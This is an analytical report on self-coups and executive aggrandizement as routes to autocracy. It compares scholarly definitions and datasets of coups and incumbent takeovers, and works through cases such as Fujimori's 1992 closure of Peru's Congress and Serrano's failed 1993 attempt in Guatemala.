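# Self-coups and executive aggrandizement as the main modern route to autocracy

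## What are self-coups and executive aggrandizement?

In a self-coup (*autogolpe* in Spanish), a sitting leader moves suddenly and illegally against other parts of the state, such as the legislature or the courts, to keep or extend power. Executive aggrandizement is slower. An elected president or prime minister weakens the checks on the office one after another, mostly by legal means, without suspending democratic institutions outright. Peru's President Alberto Fujimori carried out the best-known self-coup when he dissolved Congress in 1992. Hungary under Viktor Orbán and Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan are the usual examples of aggrandizement. Both forms have drawn more attention since the end of the Cold War, as old-style coups against democracies became rarer.

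Scholars also use the terms "executive coup," "constitutional coup," "slow-motion coup," "autocoup" and "power grab," and those who use the same term often count different events.

### Coups and coups in reverse

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites inside the state to unseat the sitting executive. A military coup is one that the armed forces lead. In December 1964, South Vietnamese officers dissolved the provisional legislature and arrested political leaders, but they left the president in place, so Powell and Thyne did not count this as a coup. A leader who seizes extra power is not staging a coup under this definition either, because nobody is trying to unseat him. Powell and Thyne removed 52 such events from their list.

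The political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright, writing in Asia Times in December 2024, describe self-coups as "coups in reverse," in which the incumbent takes or sponsors illegal action against other people in the regime to stay in office longer or gain power. Like ordinary coups, self-coups require a concrete, observable, illegal act.

Other definitions are narrower. Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) defines an "executive coup" as one in which a freely elected leader suspends the constitution outright and amasses power in one sweep. Maxwell Cameron's 1998 definition, quoted in Zhu's *Coups and Autocoups*, also requires the leader to dissolve congress and rule by decree until new elections and a referendum ratify a stronger executive, which resembles what happened in Peru. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook* (2018) includes the imposition of an autocratic regime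 in its definition of an "auto-coup". That would seem to exclude failed attempts such as South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law in December 2024, which collapsed within hours but which Chin and Wright list as a self-coup attempt.

An *incumbent takeover* is any expansion of power by a sitting leader, fast or slow, that removes the main constraints on that leader. *Incumbent takeovers* (Baturo and Tolstrup 2023) uses the term in this wide sense. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) uses it only for incremental, quasi-legal steps, and *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown* uses it only for cases in which gradual consolidation ends in an authoritarian regime. This report uses the wide sense because it is more useful for comparing the fast and slow forms.

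| Term | Who acts | Against what | Pace | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military coup | The armed forces | The sitting executive | Sudden | Illegal |
| Self-coup | The sitting leader | Legislature, courts, election winners | Sudden | Illegal |
| Executive aggrandizement | An elected leader | Other state bodies and the opposition's chance to win | Gradual | Mostly legal |
| Incumbent takeover | Any sitting leader | Any main constraint on the leader | Either | Either |

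Sudden power grabs are usually illegal and gradual ones usually legal, but there are exceptions. In Ecuador, President Rafael Correa won a referendum in 2007 on electing a constitutional assembly, and the new assembly then forced the sitting Congress into permanent recess and took over its lawmaking. The change was abrupt, but it had the backing of a popular vote. Other leaders break the law quietly over years, for instance by instructing judges or intelligence agencies to go after opponents. Because of such cases, the yes-or-no question "was it a coup?" often gets a poor answer.

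### Bermeo's kinds of backsliding

Bermeo coined the term "executive aggrandizement" as part of a broader classification of *democratic backsliding*, which she defines as the state-led weakening or elimination of institutions that sustain an existing democracy. She thought "backsliding" was too broad to be very useful unless it was divided into specific types. Her six types form three pairs, each with a blunt older form and a subtler one that she sees replacing it.

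Coups by people outside the executive can be open-ended or promissory. In an *open-ended coup*, the classic Cold War type, soldiers took power and set no date for giving it back. In a *promissory coup*, the coup-makers publicly promise to hold elections and restore democracy soon. The general who led Haiti's 1991 coup called it "a correction of the democratic process". The promises have a poor record. Honduras held elections five months after its 2009 coup, but Gambia, Pakistan and Fiji each waited more than six years. The coup-makers or their favoured candidates won half of the post-coup elections that Western observers rated acceptable.

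Sitting leaders can move toward autocracy through an executive coup, which is a self-coup by an elected leader, or through executive aggrandizement. The defining feature of aggrandizement, according to Bermeo, is that each change to the institutions comes about through a vote of some kind or through the lawful decree of someone who won office in a free election, so the leader can claim a democratic mandate for it. Between 2006 and 2008, for example, President Abdoulaye Wade of Senegal restricted the right to protest, interfered with the timing of elections, rewrote the legislature's rules to hold back a possible challenger, and set up an upper house in which most members owed him their seats. It is hard to prove bad intent from any single change of this kind, because established democracies also change their electoral and media laws regularly.

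Bermeo's last pair concerns elections. Stuffing ballot boxes on election day has given way to *strategic election manipulation*, which happens long before the vote and rarely breaks the law in an obvious way. Incumbents spend public money on their campaigns, restrict rivals' access to the media, pack the electoral commission, or find a legal reason to keep a candidate off the ballot. Leaders often combine election manipulation with aggrandizement, and later definitions tend to merge the two.

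### Accountability, and when a democracy has broken down

An aggrandizing leader dismantles the checks on executive power, which are usually classified by where they come from. *Horizontal accountability* comes from other state bodies, such as courts that can strike down a decree, legislatures that can investigate a minister, and auditors who can examine government accounts. *Vertical accountability* comes from voters, through elections. *Unwelcome Change* (Waldner and Lust, 2018) adds that accountability requires both answerability, meaning that officials must publicize and justify what they do, and punishment, meaning that someone can penalize them for it. A parliament that can summon the prime minister but can do nothing afterwards provides only answerability.

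*Beyond Democratic Backsliding* (Laebens, 2023) uses this division to define aggrandizement. A democratically elected leader is aggrandizing when the leader weakens both kinds of accountability at roughly the same time, or visibly tries to, without suspending democratic institutions altogether. The definition requires both because a government that changes only its relations with the courts, or only the electoral rules, may be experimenting within democratic bounds, while one that removes the bodies able to veto its decisions and also tilts the next election is clearing the way to rule alone.

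To measure executive aggrandizement, Laebens uses data from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg that gathers the judgments of country experts. Five of her indicators track horizontal checks, including purges of judges, government compliance with the high court, and whether the legislature investigates the executive in practice. Seven track vertical checks, including harassment of journalists, voter intimidation, and the autonomy of the body that runs elections. She identifies a possible case when at least one indicator of each type shows a statistically credible decline over five years, then checks that the country was a democracy when the leader first won. Laebens counts the press and civic groups as vertical checks, but other scholars give civil society its own category, *diagonal* accountability.

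The definition describes an attempt, which can fail. Bermeo's wording makes it easier to confuse what a leader does with what happens to the country, and Laebens complains that researchers have too often picked their cases by looking for democracies that had already decayed. An attempt is distinct from *democratic breakdown*, the point at which a country no longer meets a stated minimum standard for democracy. A successful self-coup usually makes the date of breakdown obvious because it suspends institutions all at once, but gradual aggrandizement seldom does. Bermeo expects aggrandizement to end more often in ambiguous or hybrid systems. When it does cause breakdown, the result is typically an *electoral autocracy*, which still holds multiparty elections, but not ones free or fair enough to count as democratic.

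A leader who doesn't cross that line can still achieve *entrenchment*, meaning changes that make a leader or party hard to remove even after losing public support. A country with an entrenched ruling party may still be a democracy on most scales.

The point at which a democracy becomes an autocracy depends on the measure used. Laebens concedes that the cutoff between democracy and electoral autocracy is hard to defend in some cases. Waldner and Lust report that the main measures agree well on which countries are democratic (an average correlation of about 0.85) but poorly on which ones are changing (0.33). Anyone who says that a democracy "broke down" in a given year therefore needs to name the measure used, especially when the decline was slow.

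### Three routes to aggrandizement

What a leader already controls largely determines which checks the leader attacks first. Riedl, McCoy and colleagues compared 15 countries in *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries* and found three routes to executive aggrandizement.

- **Legislative capture:** a leader with a disciplined majority party uses parliament to pass the laws that weaken courts, media and opposition, as in Hungary, Turkey and India.
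- **Plebiscitary override:** a popular leader without a majority goes around the legislature by referendum, often to elect an assembly that rewrites the constitution, as in Venezuela and Ecuador.
- **Executive power grab:** a leader who lacks both a majority and the votes to win a referendum acts alone, by decree, by loyalist appointments or by shutting other institutions down, as in Tunisia.

Legislative capture is the most common route in Riedl and colleagues' sample, and they consider it especially hard to resist. The opposition sits in parliament until a late stage, so people disagree about whether democracy is in danger and are slower to form coalitions against the leader. Riedl and colleagues also describe a fourth path, *elite collusion*, in which rival elites share power among themselves at the citizens' expense. It need not produce a dominant executive, although in Nicaragua it opened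 the way for Daniel Ortega's return to the presidency.

Leaders switch routes when their circumstances change. Correa's party held no seats in Ecuador's legislature when he became president. Overriding the legislature gave him a friendly assembly, and later he could work through an ordinary majority. Tunisian President Kais Saied closed parliament by force in 2021 and afterwards held a referendum on a new constitution.

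Riedl and colleagues treat the self-coup as the most dramatic kind of executive power grab, and therefore as a route to aggrandizement, while Bermeo and Laebens treat self-coups and aggrandizement as separate. The distinction is worth keeping because a leader who sends troops to close a parliament needs different help and runs different risks from one who passes a bill. Under this distinction, Saied's move in 2021 was a self-coup, while slower power grabs through decrees and appointments are aggrandizement.

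### Boundary cases

Goldsmith compared eight datasets and found no consensus even on where and when self-coups have happened.

In 2017 Bolivia's courts let President Evo Morales get past his term limit. Chin and Wright grant that such a move may damage democracy, but they do not call it a self-coup, because the procedure for changing the law was constitutional. This rule is easy to apply, but it is reliable only if the courts are independent, since a leader who has already packed them can get a favourable ruling on almost anything. In *Autocoups Redefined*, Zhu (2024) instead counts as a self-coup every case in which incumbents extend their own mandated term, however legal it looks. Zhu argues that a legitimate change to the rules of succession would apply only to later leaders.

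Zhu's rule would include Morales. It also groups Carlos Menem, who had Argentina's constitution amended so that he could stand for re-election, with François Duvalier of Haiti, who declared himself president for life. Because the test is whether a leader stays in office too long, Fujimori's closing of Congress in 1992 did not count until the 1993 constitution allowed him a second term. A definition that leaves out the textbook case for a year probably uses the wrong feature, at least for anyone who cares about courts and legislatures. Morales's term extension looks more like a step in aggrandizement than a self-coup.

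Scholars disagree over whether President Donald Trump attempted a self-coup after losing the 2020 US election. He pressed local officials and Vice President Mike Pence to overturn his defeat but did not suspend the constitution, so the episode falls outside Bermeo's definition of an executive coup. Laebens reserves "self-coup" for a suspension of democratic institutions backed by military power. Chin and Wright include the episode among self-coup attempts because they count leaders who try to coerce officials or legislators into reversing an election loss. The German political scientist Aurel Croissant gave a similar reason in OPB's *Lessons from South Korea's martial law crisis* (2025), describing both the American and the Korean events as attempts "to prevent another branch of government from performing its constitutional duties". His test identifies what the two had in common, but it is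 too broad on its own, since a president who ignores a parliamentary subpoena also obstructs another branch, and few would call that a coup. The argument for calling the American case a self-coup attempt also rests largely on Trump's aim of keeping an office that voters had given to someone else.

Baturo and Tolstrup class both Xi Jinping's growing authority in China and Orbán's in Hungary as incumbent takeovers, although China was not a democracy to begin with. They include both democracies and autocracies because leaders close parliaments and evade term limits in each, and because a long takeover may start in a democracy and finish in an autocracy, as Hugo Chávez's did in Venezuela. That breadth is useful for studying how leaders shed constraints. But Xi's rise cannot be executive aggrandizement, which requires an elected executive, and it cannot have caused a democratic breakdown. A tally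 of incumbent takeovers will therefore overstate the number of democracies that leaders have ended unless it excludes autocracies and failed attempts.

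## Have elected incumbents replaced soldiers as the main threat to democracies?

Since about 2000, elected leaders have ended democracies far more often than soldiers have, though how much more often depends on how democracy and breakdown are defined. It is easier to show that takeovers by incumbents make up a larger share of breakdowns than that they have become more frequent, because their share would rise even if coups had simply become rarer. Most of the data also stop before, or soon after, a run of African coups began in 2020.

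### Counting Freedom House's downgrades

The most direct count, in Svolik's *Polarization versus Democracy* (2019), uses the ratings of Freedom House, an American organisation that classes countries each year as Free, Partly Free or Not Free. Svolik collected every case between 1973 and 2018 in which Freedom House lowered a country from Free or Partly Free, and sorted them by what had happened in each country. His term "executive takeover" covers any subversion of democracy by an elected incumbent, so his figures combine self-coups and gradual aggrandizement.

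| What happened | Downgrades | Share of all 197 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive takeover | 88 | 45% |
| Military coup | 46 | 23% |
| State authority decayed through political instability | 21 | 11% |
| An unelected executive became more repressive | 15 | 8% |
| Civil conflict escalated | 14 | 7% |
| Unclear | 13 | 7% |

The takeovers include those of Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela, Vladimir Putin in Russia and Erdoğan in Turkey. They make up 45% of all downgrades and 48% of the 184 that Svolik could classify. Their share rises to 66% (88 of 134) if only takeovers and coups are counted.

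Svolik's argument depends on the higher figure, because he doesn't regard the other classified cases as democratic breakdowns. Excluding the 15 countries with unelected executives is easy to accept, since they weren't democracies. Excluding the 35 cases of instability and civil conflict is more debatable, because an elected government that loses half its territory to rebels may no longer meet any reasonable standard for democracy, even if neither the president nor the army set out to end democracy. Including those 35 cases lowers the takeovers' share to 52%, which is still nearly twice the coups' 27%.

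Before the 1990s, takeovers by elected incumbents were only slightly more common than coups. Since the 2000s, according to Svolik, they have accounted for four out of every five democratic breakdowns.

The four-in-five figure may be too high. Freedom House's middle category is broad, and a president can push a country from Partly Free to Not Free even though most scholars would not have called it a democracy before. Svolik's method may also count one slow takeover twice. A country that slides from Free to Partly Free, and years later to Not Free, is downgraded twice, whereas a coup can take a country from Free to Not Free in one downgrade.

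Takeovers by elected incumbents can also be recorded years late. Freedom House lowered Hungary to Partly Free only in 2019, after Orbán had governed for two terms, and Turkey to Not Free only in 2018, when Erdoğan had been in power for more than a decade. Coups appear in the figures almost at once, but an incumbent's takeover that began in the 1990s can be counted in the 2000s, and one still under way in 2018 may be missing altogether.

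These problems are too small to reverse the result for recent decades. Even if half of the takeovers since the 2000s were duplicates, or happened in countries that had never been democratic, takeovers would still outnumber coups by two to one. The more serious limitation is that the share of takeovers doesn't measure how dangerous elected leaders have become. It would also have risen if soldiers had stopped staging coups while presidents behaved as before.

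### Does the risk fall as a democracy gets older?

Svolik's earlier study, *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014), measures the danger more directly. It estimates the risk that a democracy breaks down in a given year of its life, separately for coups and for takeovers by incumbents.

Svolik used a change-point model to test whether the survival records of many democracies show an age at which the yearly risk falls by a large and statistically significant amount and stays lower. If there is such an age, he says that democracies "consolidate" at that point. He infers consolidation from the fall in risk, instead of trying to measure it directly through, say, the strength of a country's courts or the attitudes of its citizens.

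*The hunt for stable democracy* (Svolik, 2014) counts 90 democratic breakdowns between 1789 and 2008. Military coups caused 55 of them (61%) and executive takeovers 27 (30%). Of the other eight, six happened during civil wars and two during popular uprisings.

He found a clear change point in the yearly risk of a coup, which falls from 1 in 33 to 1 in 200 after about two decades. Nearly half of all new democracies would suffer a coup within 20 years at the first rate, compared with about a tenth at the second. He found no such drop for takeovers. He compares the risk of a coup to a childhood disease that a democracy outgrows, while the risk from an over-powerful executive persists.

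The takeover half of this finding is less certain. There were only 27 takeovers in more than two centuries, so a statistical test could easily miss a real but moderate fall in risk as democracies age. The result is good reason not to assume that an old democracy is safe from its own leaders because it is safe from its army, but it doesn't establish that the risk of takeover is equal at every age.

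In Asia Times, Chin and Wright write that self-coups typically don't happen in long-established democracies, which seems to contradict Svolik. They credit "democratic capital", the civic and social assets that a country builds up over a long democratic history. Both claims may be true, because Svolik's takeovers include gradual ones. An old democracy could be well protected against a president who sends troops into parliament but not against one who changes the electoral law, though Svolik's category is too broad to test this.

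Svolik's two studies also seem to disagree about the Cold War. His 2014 work describes coups as the main way democracies broke down in that period, while his 2019 article shows incumbent takeovers already slightly ahead before the 1990s. This is probably because the Freedom House series used in the 2019 article begins in 1973, which leaves out the first half of the Cold War, and counts declines in Partly Free countries as well as full democracies. The longer series is probably the better baseline for the claim that incumbents "replaced" soldiers, since soldiers were never clearly ahead in the shorter one.

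The falling risk of coups could explain part of the shift without any change in how leaders behave. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly risk of an incumbent takeover is 1 in 100 at every age of a democracy. In a new democracy, with a 1 in 33 risk of a coup, takeovers would cause about a quarter of breakdowns. Once the risk of a coup had fallen to 1 in 200, they would cause two thirds, even though they were no more frequent. As the world's democracies get older, takeovers will therefore tend to make up more of the breakdowns. But aging can't explain the whole shift, because a democracy founded around 1990 didn't turn 20 until around 2010, and takeovers' share of breakdowns began to climb well before that.

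Coups and incumbent takeovers are both more likely in poor countries and in stagnating economies. Coups are most likely in former military dictatorships such as Egypt and Thailand, according to Svolik, while takeovers tend to happen in new democracies that have a lot of natural resources or a presidential constitution, such as Russia and Venezuela.

A coup can also pre-empt a takeover by an elected incumbent. Mohamed Morsi won Egypt's presidency in June 2012, and within months he had given himself broad powers by decree and replaced key generals, judges and prosecutors. The army removed him in July 2013. His removal is counted as a coup, and as Svolik says, nobody will ever know whether Morsi would have allowed a competitive election at the end of his term. Some past coups may have stopped takeovers that were about to happen, which therefore don't appear in the record. With fewer coups, more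 would-be autocrats have time to complete their takeovers.

### Four lists of power grabs

Svolik's studies compare takeovers with coups. Several other researchers have listed power grabs by incumbents separately, which should show whether they are becoming more common. Their counts differ enormously. For example, *Leadership Transitions and Survival* (Zhu 2024) counts only "autocoups", Zhu's term for overstaying in office.

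| List | What it includes | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baturo and Tolstrup | Power expansion by a sitting leader, in democracies and autocracies | 1918–2019 | 495 events by 279 leaders |
| Goldsmith | Rapid moves by a sitting leader to keep or extend power illegitimately | 1950–2022 | 147 |
| Zhu | Extensions of a leader's time in office past the original limit, in democracies and autocracies | 1945–2023 | 83 |
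| Chin and Wright, Asia Times | Illegal acts by democratically elected leaders against others in the regime | 1945–2024 | 46 |

The largest count is more than ten times the smallest, mostly because their definitions differ. Zhu kept 50 of the 279 cases in Baturo and Tolstrup's data and excluded the other 229 because the leader had gained power without trying to stay in office longer. He also added 33 cases of his own. Goldsmith left out 90 incidents that didn't fully meet his criteria, so applying them slightly more loosely could have raised his total by 60%.

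The lists also overlap less than their titles suggest. In 54 of Zhu's 83 cases, the leader changed the rules to allow re-election, abolished term limits or became leader for life. Chin and Wright exclude such changes when they are legal.

An event on one of these lists is also not necessarily a democratic breakdown, so none of the four totals measures how many democracies elected leaders have ended. For example, Zhu counts Fernando Henrique Cardoso among the Latin American leaders who extended their time in office, but he left after two terms as president of Brazil, and the country was still a democracy.

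Of the 83 autocoups in Zhu's data, 30 took place in democracies, 29 of which were presidential. Of the 493 coups and coup attempts he takes from Powell and Thyne's data, 99 took place in democracies. The share was therefore higher for autocoups (36% against 20%), but over the whole postwar period democracies still faced more than three times as many coups as autocoups.

A fall in the number of coups worldwide is poor evidence about democracies, because four out of five coups in Zhu's comparison happened outside them. Such a fall may largely reflect dictators becoming safer from their own armies.

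Even counts of coups vary between datasets. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts between 1945 and early 2026, plus 281 conspiracies. That is far more than Powell and Thyne's 493, although their count starts five years later. Peyton, Bajjalieh and colleagues (2026) added 67 events in a single revision of the *Cline Center Coup d’État Project Dataset*, 47 of which they found by checking their records against Colpus, a dataset Chin and Wright helped build. Coups are hard to miss, so if specialists are still finding dozens of them, lists of quieter power grabs are surely less complete.

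The threat depends on how much damage each event does as well as how many there are. Zhu compared countries' scores on Polity, a scale from full autocracy to full democracy, before and after coups and autocoups between 1950 and 2018. His model compares each country with itself over time, so lasting differences between countries don't distort the result. Scores fell sharply after a coup but typically returned to their earlier level within two years, whereas after an autocoup they fell and stayed down. Part of this difference may come from coups against dictators, which have less democracy to destroy and can open the way to elections. Zhu's result is therefore a better guide to coups in general than to coups against democracies.

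### Are self-coups becoming more or less common?

In 2016, Bermeo wrote that executive coups were declining and that slower, more legal methods were replacing them. But Chin and Wright say self-coups are becoming more common. According to Asia Times, a third of their 46 cases, or about 15, occurred in the decade before December 2024, more than in any other ten-year period since the Second World War. The average for earlier decades was between four and five.

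Most of the disagreement arises because Chin and Wright define self-coups more broadly than Bermeo does. Only about one in five of the leaders in their data suspended or annulled the constitution, as Bermeo's definition requires, so applying it would leave roughly nine cases in eight decades. Only a quarter of the attempts involved an emergency declaration like Yoon's in South Korea. Attacks on opposition parties and interference in elections were much more common, and about 40% of the attempts explicitly aimed to undermine an election or keep its winner out of office. Bermeo would classify many of these as election manipulation or executive aggrandizement, or would not count them at all.

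So dramatic self-coups like Fujimori's may well have become rarer while other illegal moves by elected leaders became more common. Bermeo's account also differs from Chin and Wright's because most of the recent cases on their list happened after she wrote. There were also many more elected leaders in 2020 than in 1960, and therefore more people who could attempt a self-coup. The published counts don't adjust for this, so they can't show that any one president has become more likely to try.

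Chin and Wright go further and say that self-coups have been the leading cause of democratic breakdown since the early 1990s. This is hard to reconcile with the other counts. Their list has 46 self-coups, including failed ones and ones from before 1973, while Svolik has 88 executive takeovers. Even if every self-coup on the list caused one of his downgrades, 42 downgrades would need another explanation. Some of those might be second downgrades of the same country, or involve countries that Chin and Wright don't class as democracies. But the gap is large enough to suggest that gradual aggrandizement caused many of the downgrades.

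### Why the shift might have happened

A popular explanation is that foreign governments and international organisations punish coups but mostly tolerate legal manoeuvres. After the Cold War, Western governments had less reason to support friendly juntas, and many began to cut off aid or recognition when soldiers seized power. American law, for example, restricts aid to a government after a military coup deposes the country's elected leader, but that restriction doesn't apply when a president packs the courts.

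The African Union's written rules are broader, since its charter on democracy treats some constitutional amendments as illegitimate ways of holding on to power. But when President Alpha Condé of Guinea brought in a new constitution in 2020 that let him run for a third term, the Union took no step comparable to its suspension of the country after soldiers overthrew him in 2021. An ambitious leader could conclude that changing the constitution to stay in power is less likely to bring suspension than a coup.

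Zimbabwe is a more recent case of the legal route. President Emmerson Mnangagwa's second and final term ends in 2028. In October 2025 his party, ZANU-PF, resolved to keep him in office until 2030 by changing the law. Like Morales's extension in Bolivia, a longer term would count as an autocoup under Zhu's definition but, if legally approved, not as a self-coup under Chin and Wright's. Donor rules that mention only coups would not apply to it.

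Zhu points to a simpler reason why such cases have multiplied in Africa. Before 1991, most of the continent had personalist or military rulers, and few constitutions limited a president's terms. In the 1990s, many countries adopted multiparty elections and term limits together, and some leaders evaded the new limits. Because the limits were new, violations and compliance could both rise. Zhu therefore warns against concluding that leaders have become less law-abiding, since African presidents now leave office more regularly than in earlier decades.

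Chin and Wright attribute the recent rise in self-coups to the growth of personalist politics and the decline of anti-coup norms, meaning that democracies have become less ready to withhold recognition, aid or trade deals from coup leaders. This can be reconciled with the argument that penalties pushed leaders toward legal methods if the penalties were strong in the 1990s and 2000s and weakened later. Strong penalties would have favoured gradual aggrandizement over open force, and weaker ones would make both presidents and soldiers more likely to use force again. Chin and Wright say that their explanation needs more research.

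The little statistical evidence on foreign pressure after a self-coup is discouraging. Goldsmith found that more international economic aid after a self-coup tended to go with a lower probability of competitive elections. He presents this as an illustration of how his data can be used. It doesn't show that aid props up the leader, since donors may send more money to countries that are in worse trouble. Still, it doesn't support the idea that donors reliably use aid to bring elections back.

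A different kind of substitution may also have reduced the number of military coups. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* links the decline to a rise in "new coups", in which courts or protest movements bring a government down. If that is right, some people who would once have called on the army now have other ways to remove a leader. Because new coups push incumbents out, they fit neither of Svolik's categories, incumbent takeovers and military coups, and a comparison of the two would miss them.

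### Could soldiers come back?

The period since 1990 is short, but *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers more than 1,900 regimes in 197 countries and territories between 1789 and 2016. It defines a regime as the formal or informal rules that are essential for choosing leaders and keeping them in power, and it sorts the ways regimes end into 14 categories. The two most common are coups and "incumbent-guided transformations".

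Research has found that the frequency of regime breakdown, and of particular kinds of breakdown, has moved in cycles, with no steady trend. Regime changes were especially common from the First World War until a few years after the Cold War. The scarcity of coups against democracies around 2010 may therefore not be permanent.

However, Djuve and colleagues' evidence bears only loosely on the claim that incumbents have replaced soldiers as the main threat, because incumbent-guided transformations include dictators' decisions to liberalize as well as self-coups. The data also cover autocracies as well as democracies, and they divide history into more regimes than an earlier dataset does. That dataset contains 487 regimes, while Djuve and colleagues count 925 in the country-years that overlap with it. For example, the earlier dataset records Iran under the Shahs as one regime from 1925 to 1979,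 but they split it into several, divided by the Allied invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953. The finding that carries over best to democracies is that regimes mixing democratic and autocratic features were clearly more likely to end both through coups and through transformations led by the incumbent. An incumbent's half-finished takeover may therefore leave a country more exposed to a military coup.

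Coups in Africa since 2020 have kept the question open. By the end of 2025, soldiers had seized power in Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso, Niger, Gabon, Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau, including twice each in Mali and Burkina Faso. Other attempts failed within hours, as in Benin in December 2025. In their data, Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful only if its leaders hold power for at least seven days.

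These coups weaken any claim that soldiers no longer matter, but many of them didn't overthrow a democracy. Members of one family had ruled Gabon since 1967. Sudan had an unelected transitional government. The second coups in Mali and Burkina Faso removed leaders who owed their positions to the first. In Guinea, soldiers overthrew Condé a year after his new constitution had let him seek a third term, so an incumbent had already done much of the damage to democracy there.

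The clearest counterexamples are Mali in 2020, Burkina Faso in January 2022 and Niger in 2023, where soldiers removed presidents who had won competitive elections. All three countries had been through earlier coups and had fairly young multiparty systems under severe pressure from armed insurgencies. These cases roughly fit Svolik's model, in which the risk of a coup is highest in new democracies. Older and richer democracies haven't seen anything comparable.

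It is unknown how the recent coups would change the four-in-five figure, because Svolik's data end in 2018 and Baturo and Tolstrup's in 2019, so neither includes any of them. A cluster of three coups in the Sahel could noticeably lower incumbent takeovers' share over a five-year window without changing the picture for democracies elsewhere. Elected leaders seem to be the main threat in most established democracies, but in the poorest and newest ones the army still seems at least as serious a danger.

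### Do experts exaggerate the decline?

Another objection is that most measures of democracy rely on expert judgement, and experts can change their standards without noticing. The American political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argue that this may account for much of the apparent worldwide decline in democracy. They looked at indicators that depend less on judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections and whether leaders respect their term limits. The global averages of these indicators showed little decline over the decade or so in which the expert ratings were falling.

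Little and Meng reason that if leaders everywhere were tilting elections in their own favour, incumbents should be losing less often, but on the whole they weren't. Constant news about democracy in danger may have made experts gloomier, so that they now mark down conduct they would once have let pass. Little and Meng accept that democracy has got worse in particular countries, but doubt that it has declined on average worldwide.

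V-Dem researchers replied that the supposedly objective indicators also require judgement to code, and that they omit much of what aggrandizing leaders do. A president can capture the courts and broadcasters years before this affects an election result, and may still lose. The researchers also found little evidence that their coders had generally become harsher. Election defeats are a late and crude signal, but it is also hard to prove that hundreds of experts have kept the same standard over decades when nobody can observe that standard directly.

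The displacement claim could hold even if Little and Meng were entirely right about the average, because it concerns how democracies end, and the mix of causes can change while the total stays flat. Their argument still matters for measuring that mix, because coups are easy to identify, while a gradual takeover consists of many small steps that someone has to judge. More pessimistic experts would therefore record more takeovers but the same number of coups, which would raise the takeovers' share.

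Svolik's count rests on Freedom House's judgements, so it is open to the same doubt. But for coups to have been as common as takeovers from 1973 to 2018, 42 of his 88 takeovers would have to be false alarms. Since the 2000s, takeovers have made up four in five cases, so three quarters of them would have to be false alarms. Pessimistic experts could plausibly have added some marginal cases, but not that many.

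## How does a self-coup work, and what decides its outcome?

A president can't close a legislature alone. Soldiers have to block the doors, officials have to carry out the decrees, and judges and party allies have to accept the result or at least keep quiet. *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* (Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze, 2022) points out that a president who gives illegal orders needs accomplices, while an army can bring down a government without outside help. A self-coup usually succeeds when those accomplices expect one another to go along, and it can collapse within hours when they don't.

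### Fujimori closes Peru's Congress

Alberto Fujimori won Peru's presidency in 1990 as an outsider, and his party held only about a fifth of the seats in Congress. He inherited hyperinflation and a war with Shining Path, a Maoist insurgency. Congress let him legislate by decree for part of 1991 but later began to amend or repeal the decrees that widened the army's powers. In 1992 he demanded extraordinary powers against terrorism, and Congress resisted. Pion-Berlin and colleagues say his lack of seats made passing laws difficult but not impossible. He could have built coalitions with other parties but chose not to.

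The army's leaders, including its commander, General Nicolás Hermoza, agreed to the plan in advance. Vladimiro Montesinos, a former army captain who ran the intelligence service in practice, had helped Fujimori promote loyal officers. Many officers also had reason to support the plan because they wanted fewer limits on how they fought Shining Path.

On the night of 5 April 1992, Fujimori announced on television that he was dissolving Congress and reorganising the courts. Tanks surrounded the Congress building and kept lawmakers out. Soldiers confined leading politicians to their homes and detained journalists, and the military command publicly endorsed the president. Over the next few weeks Fujimori dismissed 13 Supreme Court judges and more than a hundred lower judges and prosecutors. He also shut down the court that ruled on constitutional questions.

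Members of the dissolved Congress met privately and swore in the first vice-president, Máximo San Román, as the lawful president. But he had no soldiers, and no ministry took orders from him. About four in five Peruvians told pollsters they approved of Fujimori's self-coup.

Foreign governments had more influence than the domestic opposition. The United States suspended most of its aid, and the Organization of American States (OAS) pressed for a return to elected rule. In May Fujimori promised the OAS that Peru would elect a new congress to write a constitution. Several of the main parties boycotted the vote in November 1992, and Fujimori's supporters won a majority. Foreign pressure brought back elections, but not the old Congress or the dismissed judges.

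Voters narrowly approved the new constitution in 1993. It allowed a president to serve two consecutive terms, and Fujimori won re-election in 1995. Zhu recounts that Fujimori's allies in Congress then passed a law of "authentic interpretation" that let him run again in 2000. He won after his opponent withdrew from the second round alleging fraud. Within months a video showed Montesinos bribing an opposition legislator, the government collapsed, and Fujimori fled to Japan, having stayed in power for eight years after the self-coup.

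### Why the same plan failed in Guatemala

On 25 May 1993 Guatemala's President Jorge Serrano closely followed Fujimori's example by dissolving Congress and the Supreme Court, suspending parts of the constitution and censoring the press. Like Fujimori, he lacked a majority and was fighting an insurgency. Prosecutors were also investigating him for corruption, which he feared would lead to impeachment, according to Pion-Berlin and colleagues.

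Serrano lasted a week. The Constitutional Court kept meeting and ruled against his decree, and the electoral tribunal refused to organise the new elections he wanted. Newspapers defied the censors. Business associations joined trade unions and indigenous groups in opposing him, partly because the United States had threatened Guatemala's trade preferences. The army had gone along with Serrano at first, but on 1 June its commanders withdrew their support and he left the country. Congress then chose the human rights ombudsman, Ramiro de León Carpio, as president.

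Pion-Berlin and colleagues compared nine self-coup attempts in countries that were at least minimally democratic, and concluded that success depended on military backing. Leaders in Pakistan, Peru and Uruguay shut their legislatures with the support of the armed forces. Presidents in Indonesia and Ecuador lost military support and fell. By this account, Fujimori succeeded and Serrano failed because only Fujimori kept the army's support.

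Guatemala's commanders changed their minds because judges, election officials and business leaders had already refused to cooperate. Ecuador followed a similar sequence in 2005. President Lucio Gutiérrez tried to remove the Supreme Court, Congress voted to depose him, and the military escorted him out of the palace only when he refused to leave.

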